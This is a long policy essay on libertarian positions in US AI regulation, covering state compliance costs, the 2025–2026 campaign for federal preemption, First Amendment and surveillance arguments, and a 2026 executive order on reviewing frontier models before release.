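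For those rules, almost the whole saving came from covering fewer companies. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reports that the agency expected 90 percent of the businesses first covered to no longer be subject to the rules. If that left about 5,200 of the original 52,326, the average cost per business rose from about $16,000 to $27,000. The remaining businesses probably rely on automation more heavily, so compliance may not have become harder for any one of them, but it did not become much cheaper either.

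Governor Newsom had written to the agency to welcome the plan to narrow the rules, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Earlier drafts had covered technology that merely helped a person decide. The final rules cover it only if it replaces or nearly replaces human judgment, so an employer whose recruiter actually reviews the software's rankings is exempt. The narrower rules cost less but also provide less protection. Consumer Watchdog warns in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies will claim the exemption by having people approve the software's decisions "in name only".

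The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. California therefore has no observed costs for that part yet.

### Small firms that build AI and small firms that use it

The evidence supports the claim that compliance burdens small developers most. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up such a system and bring one high-risk product to market. For a company with 100 employees, the upper estimate was €401,450. Mueller's warning that a small business could pay "up to €400,000" was therefore close to the study's upper figure, although CEPS accused his center of inflating the cost. A company that already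 has a quality management system would pay much less.

But Mueller applied the figure to a business that "deploys" a high-risk system, and the developer is the one who must have a quality management system. A bakery chain that buys résumé-ranking software has to follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee it, keep its logs and tell people it uses the software. That takes staff time, but costs far less than €400,000. The chain would take on a developer's duties only if it substantially changed the software or put its own name on it.

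A small user would also pay indirectly, because vendors pass on their costs. A vendor that spends €29,277 a year on compliance and divides it evenly among 100 customers would charge each about €293 more. With five customers, each would pay nearly €5,900 more. A small user is therefore most likely to notice the law when buying specialized software that has few customers.

The American rules also spared many small users, through Colorado's partial exemption and California's revenue threshold. In *AI regulation is coming to your state*, Hartley argues that state AI laws can be "prohibitively costly" for small firms, but he gives no estimate. His example is a start-up with a customer-service tool, which would have had few obligations under Colorado's main provisions unless the tool helped decide something like a loan. His point about the number of laws is better, since a small company may have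 to pay a lawyer to learn that none of them applies. ICLE gives a stronger example, a hiring-software vendor with customers in Colorado, California and New York City that has to follow three sets of definitions and paperwork requirements.

New York City's law, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers can largely judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and many of the others may have decided that it did not. Cost forecasts usually assume that every covered company complies. If employers treat the newer laws as they have treated New York's, those laws will cost less than forecast and protect fewer people.

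## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

From 2025, libertarians put much of their effort into getting Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The proposals narrowed from a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI regulation to a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models, and their sponsors added federal versions of duties that libertarians had opposed in California.

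### R Street's "learning period"

R Street first proposed a pause on new AI rules in 2024. Thierer (2025) developed the idea in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his comments to a House committee. He preferred that Congress preempt state and local rules that obstruct interstate trade in AI, but he doubted that it could agree on how far preemption should go, so he offered a moratorium as a fallback. Congress would block certain new AI rules for a limited time at every level of government, including federal agencies. Existing laws and ordinary lawsuits would still apply.

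He expected the pause to give small companies and open-source developers time to grow, and officials time to find out which problems need new laws. At a minimum, he wanted the pause to cover bills on frontier models, like the vetoed SB 1047. He also wanted to stop laws on algorithmic discrimination like Colorado's.

Thierer's two models for a pause on state AI laws were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the commercial space law of 2004. The tax law limited only the states' power to tax, and the space law limited a federal agency. Neither is a precedent for stopping states from regulating the safety of a product for which Congress has set no safety rules. Congress also extended both limits long past their original deadlines, so opponents had some reason to expect that it would extend a pause on AI laws too.

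### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties, laws that treat AI like any other technology, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. General discrimination statutes would still have applied, but Colorado could not have enforced its special duties on hiring software, and New York City could not have required bias audits.

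This went further than Thierer's proposal, because it blocked existing AI laws and put no limit on federal agencies. It was also hardly a learning period, because it did not require anyone to study the results.

Republican leaders were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on new federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with him on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses, but abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

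The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Letters from officials are better evidence of how unpopular the idea was. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the Senate version. House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and gave up in December.

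### An order and a framework

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order put pressure on states instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. Agencies were to consider withholding some grants, including part of the federal broadband money, from states that kept such laws. Every state law stayed in force unless a court struck it down or the state repealed or changed it. A court could strike down a law only if it conflicted with the Constitution or federal law, and Congress had passed no AI statute for state laws to conflict with.

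The order also called for draft legislation, and the White House published its framework in March 2026. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to put model development under federal authority. States would keep laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, along with their zoning power over data centers. The Cato Institute welcomed the framework as a division of authority between Washington and the states. Its analyst compared AI to a cake with five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), each needing a different mix of federal and state rules.

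The analogy is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. Colorado's legislature saw its discrimination law as consumer protection, while the executive order had singled it out as an example of state overreach. Congress would still have to decide which description to accept.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives two California examples. AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark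 the images, sound and video their systems generate. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups as well as to OpenAI, which is the kind of burden libertarians complain about.

Trahan's office used the word "federalize" rather than "preempt" for the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between the two. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise says the draft may preempt all three laws.

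| Proposal | What it would displace | What it would leave in force |
|---|---|---|
| R Street's learning period (April 2025) | Certain new AI rules, state and federal, for a limited time | Existing laws and lawsuits |
| House moratorium (May 2025) | Nearly all state and local rules aimed at AI, old and new, for ten years | General laws, criminal penalties, and laws that help companies deploy AI |
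| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Nothing directly | Every state law, until a court or the state itself acts |
| White House framework (March 2026) | State AI laws that impose "undue burdens", especially on model development | Child safety, fraud and consumer protection laws, and zoning |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | State laws on model development, for three years | Laws on the deployment and use of AI, general laws, and product-liability suits |

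In exchange, the largest developers would accept heavier duties than California and New York impose. They would have to undergo outside audits and hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether they were reducing catastrophic risk enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Thierer had proposed a larger role for the center, but Congress would be giving it powers close to those R Street had opposed in SB 1047. Trahan's office describes only the preemption as ending after three years. If the federal duties continued, developers could then face both federal and state rules.

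Safety groups attacked the draft because it would stop states from going further. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported criticism from industry and labor too. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but argued that Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

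On July 23 the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, describes it as a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. Larger developers would face greater duties. An endorsement on Capitol Releases praises the bill's "narrower preemption".

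In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had joined Blackburn in fighting the 2025 moratorium. At Cato, Londoño (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it unified the rules by preempting state law. Cato was therefore open to some federal regulation of frontier models on that condition.

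### What the 1,000 bills were

Supporters of preemption often begin with the number of AI bills. Thierer counted more than 900 across the country in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By July, RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) was warning of over 1,000 bills, "an unmanageable tangle that startups can't navigate".

Start-ups only have to comply with bills that become law, and most state AI bills don't. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, roughly one in ten of those introduced. Many of them dealt with the government's own use of AI, created study groups, or punished people who make sexual deepfakes. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, counted only bills that would affect private companies developing or using AI. It found 210 that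 year, of which about 20 passed. The two organizations used different definitions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the laws that impose duties on private companies probably amount to around 2 percent of all the AI measures introduced. Even fewer impose duties on AI developers rather than on the businesses that use their products.

Twenty new laws in a year can still be a burden, and the total is growing. Illinois passed its frontier-model bill in 2026, shortly before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A company may also spend money tracking bills that fail, because it can't know which ones will pass. But the number of bills introduced mostly measures legislators' interest in AI and is a poor guide to what companies must do.

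### Do state laws conflict?

In the strict sense, two laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, and examples among state AI laws are hard to find. The frontier-model laws of California and New York overlap the most, but a developer can satisfy both with largely the same documents. Illinois bans AI therapy, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots that meet certain conditions. A company can obey both states by turning off its service in Illinois, though it loses those customers.

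Differences in wording are much more common. Thierer points out that state bills define "developer", "high-risk" and even "artificial intelligence" inconsistently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found disagreement on key definitions and scope. A vendor may have to pay a lawyer to read three definitions even if it ends up doing the same thing under each. Governor Polis made a similar complaint about Colorado's law on the day he signed it, and asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach".

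The case for national rules is stronger for training than for use. A company can vary a chatbot's behavior by state, but it trains a model once, so the strictest state's training rule can become the rule for everyone. This supports the distinction Obernolte and Trahan drew between development and use.

Yet the same line leaves most of the patchwork in place. ICLE's hiring-software vendor is still the clearest example of a costly patchwork, but the June draft would preserve most of the vendor's duties because they concern how employers use the product. The draft would displace the frontier-model laws, although these closely resemble one another and apply mainly to companies that can afford lawyers.

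### One national market or fifty legislatures

Libertarians usually want to limit federal power, so the campaign divided the right. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing about the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed federal preemption while asking his own legislature for AI laws. Blackburn worried about child safety and Nashville's musicians, and later proposed a federal AI statute that Cato called heavy-handed.

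Hayek's and Wildavsky's arguments could support the dissenters. If nobody knows the right rule for a new technology, letting states try different ones helps people learn, and a bad law in one state does less damage than a bad law in all of them. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, lawmakers from seven states, ask Congress to leave them free to deal with deepfakes, lost jobs and harm to consumers. Colorado's history gives them some support, because its legislature passed a demanding law, heard the objections and replaced it before it took effect, without help from Congress.

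Thierer answers that California's experiments affect people in other states, because a Texan company that sells in California must obey laws made by legislators whom Texans cannot vote out. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states partly because states had taxed and obstructed one another's commerce in the 1780s. Thierer argued in his 2025 testimony that the Constitution therefore gives Congress the lead.

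Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt state AI laws, though whether it should is a separate question. Relying on that power is slightly awkward for libertarians, who have long fought broad readings of the commerce power. In 2004 the libertarian law professor Randy Barnett argued before the Supreme Court that the commerce power did not cover marijuana grown at home for medical use, and lost the case the following year. Defenders of preemption can reasonably distinguish the two cases, because a chatbot sold in fifty states is interstate commerce by any definition.

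Thierer went further in his April 2025 comments, suggesting that SB 1047 would have been constitutionally suspect even without action by Congress, because it reached companies outside California. The Supreme Court had made that claim harder to defend in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, but it can set conditions on what companies sell within its borders. Libertarians who want to stop laws like SB 1047 therefore mostly have to persuade Congress.

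A moratorium that only bars state AI laws may also conflict with *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 sports-betting case. The Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures not to pass laws on a subject. Congress could probably avoid this problem by giving companies a federal right to offer AI free of certain state rules, much as it did for airlines. A law that sets national duties, like the FRONTIER Act, is less open to this challenge because it clearly regulates companies.

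### A price R Street would not pay

In June 2026 news outlets reported that the White House was considering a deal in which large technology companies would back a package of online-safety bills and Congress would preempt some state AI laws in exchange. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Adam Thierer urged the companies, the public and legislators to reject the deal. The package was rumored to include the Kids Online Safety Act, the App Store Accountability Act and the NO FAKES Act, and Withrow and Thierer thought the first two violated the First Amendment.

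They also expected to get little in return. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, with so many gaps that existing state laws would survive and new ones would follow, and with federal rules added on top. This was a guess, since they did not yet know the terms of the AI part, but the draft released a week earlier did leave most state laws on AI use alone. R Street had wanted preemption for longer than almost anyone, so its refusal shows that it ranked free speech above preemption.

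### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The day after the election, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's review of the results that Democrats would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected states to fill the gap with more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms, then with a new class of rules for robots. He thought these rules would most burden small companies that build applications, and might threaten open-source AI.

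Londoño, at Cato, was more hopeful because he thought the threat of a veto could push Democrats toward a light federal law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote after the election that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto, which supports Londoño's view that they would have to compromise. But the need for Republican votes could also result in no law at all, as Thierer expects.

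Democrats have since announced both investigations and legislation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists lawmakers' plans, including incoming speaker Hakeem Jeffries's promise of a "wide-ranging" inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. This fits Thierer's forecast, although announcing an inquiry takes much less work than passing a bill.

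On November 19 Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI. In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he favors outside evaluation of models and suggests a select committee. He also asks the Senate to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Four days later Van Hollen proposed mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint committee, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

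Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state laws. Republicans may well demand preemption in return for their votes, and the president has asked for it since 2025. Libertarians would then have to decide how much federal regulation to accept to get rid of the states' rules, and Cato may accept more than R Street.

Democrats were still working out their plans on December 4, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

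## Cato's free-speech and privacy arguments

Most libertarian arguments against AI laws depend on forecasts of the burden a rule will impose, but Cato's writers also make a First Amendment argument that does not. They argue that AI models are a form of expression, so the amendment forbids some rules however small their burden. They also want strict limits on the government's use of AI.

### The encryption cases

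The legal argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" the program, his paper about it, or his plain-English instructions, though they later dropped the claim about the paper. Under rules issued in 1996, posting such a program online could count as an export, since foreigners could download it.

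In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges sided with him. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. Requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but a licensing scheme may survive if it has three safeguards:

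1. Any delay must be brief and have a fixed limit.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The government must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules fell far short. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not appeal to a court.

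The ruling is narrower than the slogan "code is speech." Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, because most people who download it want to use it, not discuss it. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even when the code is also expressive.

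### From source code to chatbots

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules, argued in June 2026 that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model's weights are numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. They are closer to machine code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and Fletcher gave no opinion on machine code. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better free-speech claim than a company that only sells access.

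Cato's free-speech argument relies more on the developer's choices. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) compares a newspaper's editorial board to a company that selects training data and decides what its chatbot will refuse to say. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies exercise protected judgment when they decide which posts to show. But the Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the state laws at issue were valid, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

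Her doubt leads to the main objection, Salib's (2024) argument that AI outputs are not protected speech. A chatbot can produce almost any sentence, so often neither the company nor the user intended the one it produces. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives the hypothetical example of a man who tells an AI system to bring down politicians who favor regulation and lets it choose the targets, words and images, which makes it hard to say that he spoke those words.

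In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) answers that Americans also have a right to receive information, whatever its source. The Supreme Court relied on this right in 1965 when it stopped the post office from holding back foreign communist propaganda. The right to receive information is the better argument for chatbots because it doesn't require anyone to have intended a particular answer. It works well against a law that bans a chatbot from discussing a subject, but it helps a company much less when its chatbot has accused a real person of an invented crime, since readers have little interest in receiving libel.

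Denying AI any free-speech protection would also affect people who use it to write. The Cato Institute's *Minnesota’s AI Free Speech Carve-Out Threatens Core Democratic Rights* (March 2026) opposes a proposal to write such a denial into Minnesota's constitution. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* warns that a journalist who drafts with a chatbot might have to hand over her prompts and unpublished text.

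### When a chatbot causes harm

The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech did not resolve it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with a Character.AI companion chatbot. When his mother sued, the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 the judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she let claims about the app's design proceed under product-liability law. The case settled without a final ruling on the question (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

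Older cases show how a court might treat a chatbot as both speech and product. Courts have held makers of faulty aeronautical charts liable, as they would the maker of a faulty compass. But in 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms. By that reasoning, parents have a stronger claim over a missing safety feature than over the ideas in a conversation. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design largely consists of decisions about what it will say.

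Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that courts can punish AI outputs that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as defamation. In 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed a radio host's defamation suit over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who saw the claim didn't believe it. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and needed no special rule for AI.

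The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the First Amendment also limits how far the FTC can treat AI outputs as deceptive. The more broadly courts apply that argument, the less libertarians can rely on existing law instead of new rules.

### Deepfakes and compelled labels

The free-speech argument has had its clearest success against California's election deepfake laws. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Newsom then signed laws against deceptive AI content in elections, and Kohls sued. One law restricted what people could post, and another required large platforms to remove or label some deceptive content.

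A federal judge blocked most of the first law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that lawmakers had "a well-founded fear of a digitally manipulated media landscape", as FIRE, a free-speech group, quotes him, but held that they could not suppress political parody and satire to address it. He also struck down the platform law because he found that it conflicted with Section 230.

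The first law allowed parody with a label, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. The judge initially let stand the requirement for a spoken label on audio-only material. Labels can therefore be constitutional if they leave the message intact.

A fake released the night before an election is harder to counter because nobody has time to correct it. Existing law sometimes applies in such cases. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a law against faking caller ID. But the fine came eight months after the primary, and a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.

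Courts more readily let the government compel businesses to disclose facts than opinions. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let it require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, provided the burden is reasonable. *AI & the First Amendment* (Coleman, 2026), a presentation for Kentucky legislators, cites a limit on this power from another NetChoice case. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online companies report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, because this forced them to give opinions about speech. A duty to publish which tests a developer ran to check whether its model could help with biological weapons, as under SB 53, looks much safer from a First Amendment challenge than a duty to rate its chatbot's political answers.

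### Age checks

Age checks burden adults' speech as well as children's. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to freeze every account until the user proves their age, for instance with a government ID or biometric data. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* notes that AU10TIX, which verified identities for TikTok, Uber and X, left personal information exposed for more than a year. RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) adds that an employee facing harassment at work might not ask for advice if she has to identify herself first.

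The Supreme Court weakened this argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. But that ruling concerned material that states may already keep from minors, and most chatbot conversations don't include such material. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring age checks in app stores, comparing it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door. An age check for sexual chatbots would therefore probably survive, while a ban on all AI companions for minors is much more likely to be struck down.

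The harm to children may still justify some rule. Companion chatbots respond personally and can keep a lonely teenager talking for hours, which a video game can't do in the same way. Parental controls or a duty to respond to signs that a user is suicidal would intrude less on adults' anonymity than requiring every user to identify themselves.

### Government pressure on what chatbots say

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which officials called a response to "woke" AI. Conservatives often cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 mostly refused to generate images of white people. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) also criticized Gemini, but he defended Google's right to build it and thought dissatisfied users could easily switch.

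The government can specify what it wants when it buys software for its own staff. But the Supreme Court has held that the government generally may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded program. An agency could ask for a neutral assistant, but probably could not demand that the company change the chatbot it sells to everyone else. This distinction is hard to apply because a company may prefer to train one model for the agency and its other customers. FIRE objects to engineers having to reshape models for each new political climate.

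Cato applied the same principle to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Inserra argued that Colorado favored one viewpoint because the law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

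His argument is weakest for software that ranks job applicants. The Supreme Court explained in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. A biased ranking is likewise part of a hiring decision. His argument is stronger for general chatbots. Colorado's law, which the state replaced in May, exempted many of them from its strictest duties, but only if their providers prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, which gave companies a reason to suppress lawful speech.

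Private companies can also restrict what people read. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that technology companies will impose their ideology through AI and that the market will not stop them. Inserra replies that chatbots lack the network effects of social media, since users don't need their friends to be on the same service. That is true, but an assistant may be harder to leave if it remembers years of conversations or comes built into a phone. Competition protects users only if they have good alternatives and notice when an answer is slanted.

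### Limits on surveillance

Cato's position on government use of AI is nearly the opposite of permissionless innovation. Police normally need a judge's warrant, a form of prior approval, to search a home, and Cato wants similarly firm limits on new surveillance. Matthew Feeney, then head of its emerging-technology project, told Congress that laws could restrict the most worrying police uses of facial recognition without hampering innovation.

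Much of Cato's writing in 2026 concerned Flock Safety, whose cameras read license plates for police. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) warns that the system can now track dissenters. *Restrict Surveillance Systems before America Falls down an Orwellian Abyss* (Fox, 2026) argues that such databases inevitably lead to abuse. *Surveillance Creep, from Nogales to Pawtucket* (Best, 2026) connects the cameras to powers that border communities have long lived with, and reports that some police officers also object.

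Supporters reply that cameras deter and solve crimes, and that nobody has much privacy on a public road. One photograph of a car reveals little, but thousands of cameras with a searchable database can show where its owner worships, sleeps and sees a doctor. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in 2018, when it required a warrant for a week or more of a person's cellphone location records. The case for limiting searches of the database is therefore stronger than the case for banning the cameras.

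Immigration enforcement raises the same problem, and less information about it is public. Cato's David Bier told a journalist that agents now feel free to point their phones at anyone, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE's New Surveillance State Isn't Tracking Only Immigrants*. Lawfare reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 appeared in its department's public inventory. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) says that the White House's legislative framework would protect speech on AI platforms but does not address government searches that use AI.

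### Guardrails on the power to punish

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. The government may choose another supplier, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not use their power over businesses to punish speech they dislike.

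In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written after the June order that shut down two Anthropic models, Londoño (2026) called the administration's voluntary review "a licensing system in disguise". He still opposed an "FDA for AI", but noted that a formal agency would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. In October, his *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argued that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies were as urgent as rules for the companies.

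Cato uses this reasoning to support new legislation. In a post on the Great American AI Act, it asked Congress to limit the executive powers that officials could use against AI developers, and to require officials to disclose their communications with AI companies about speech. It also wanted the bill's safety standards to be content-neutral and cover only a short list of catastrophic harms. The Center for American Progress, which usually favors more regulation than Cato does, would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review.

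Both proposals resemble the safeguards in Bernstein's case. A licensing law with narrow criteria, a short deadline and a requirement that the government prove danger in court would have a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Some supporters of strict controls are already considering such limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the Constitution constrains model licensing. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The free-speech argument is therefore much stronger against improvised orders than against licensing in general.

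### Differences from Mercatus and R Street

Cato, the Mercatus Center and R Street all worry about speech and privacy. R Street rejected a deal on preemption partly for First Amendment reasons, and Mercatus's *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties* recommends that states set policies for government purchases of personal data, since agencies can use these purchases to avoid getting a warrant. But Mercatus and R Street write about AI mainly as a question of innovation and good administration. Cato also criticizes policing and immigration enforcement themselves, which its scholars would want to limit even without AI.

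Thierer wants a larger role for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But in its post on the Great American AI Act, Cato warns that the center's "voluntary" standards could become compulsory in practice and lead companies to block lawful speech.

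## The federal government restricts model releases, 2026

Libertarians had warned against a federal license for AI models since 2023. In June 2026 officials began deciding when companies could release their strongest models, although Congress had not passed a licensing law and the president had just signed an order that disclaimed licensing.

### Mythos and the argument in May

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected partners, because criminals could have used the model too. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and had mostly tried to override state safety laws, but Mythos changed its attitude.

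By May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug," Cato's Juan Londoño reported in the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He accepted that such models could let an amateur launch a large cyberattack, but he thought the officials were overreacting. He wanted to rely on existing agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test most leading developers' models before release.

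The White House had planned a voluntary review of frontier models, which was much milder than drug-style approval. President Trump was due to sign an order creating the review on May 21, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

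Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The earlier plan gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order allowed up to 30. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe how the review would work:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
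2. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases it to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government, before any wider release.

The tests cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone design a biological virus would not make a model qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers could also decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find a danger.

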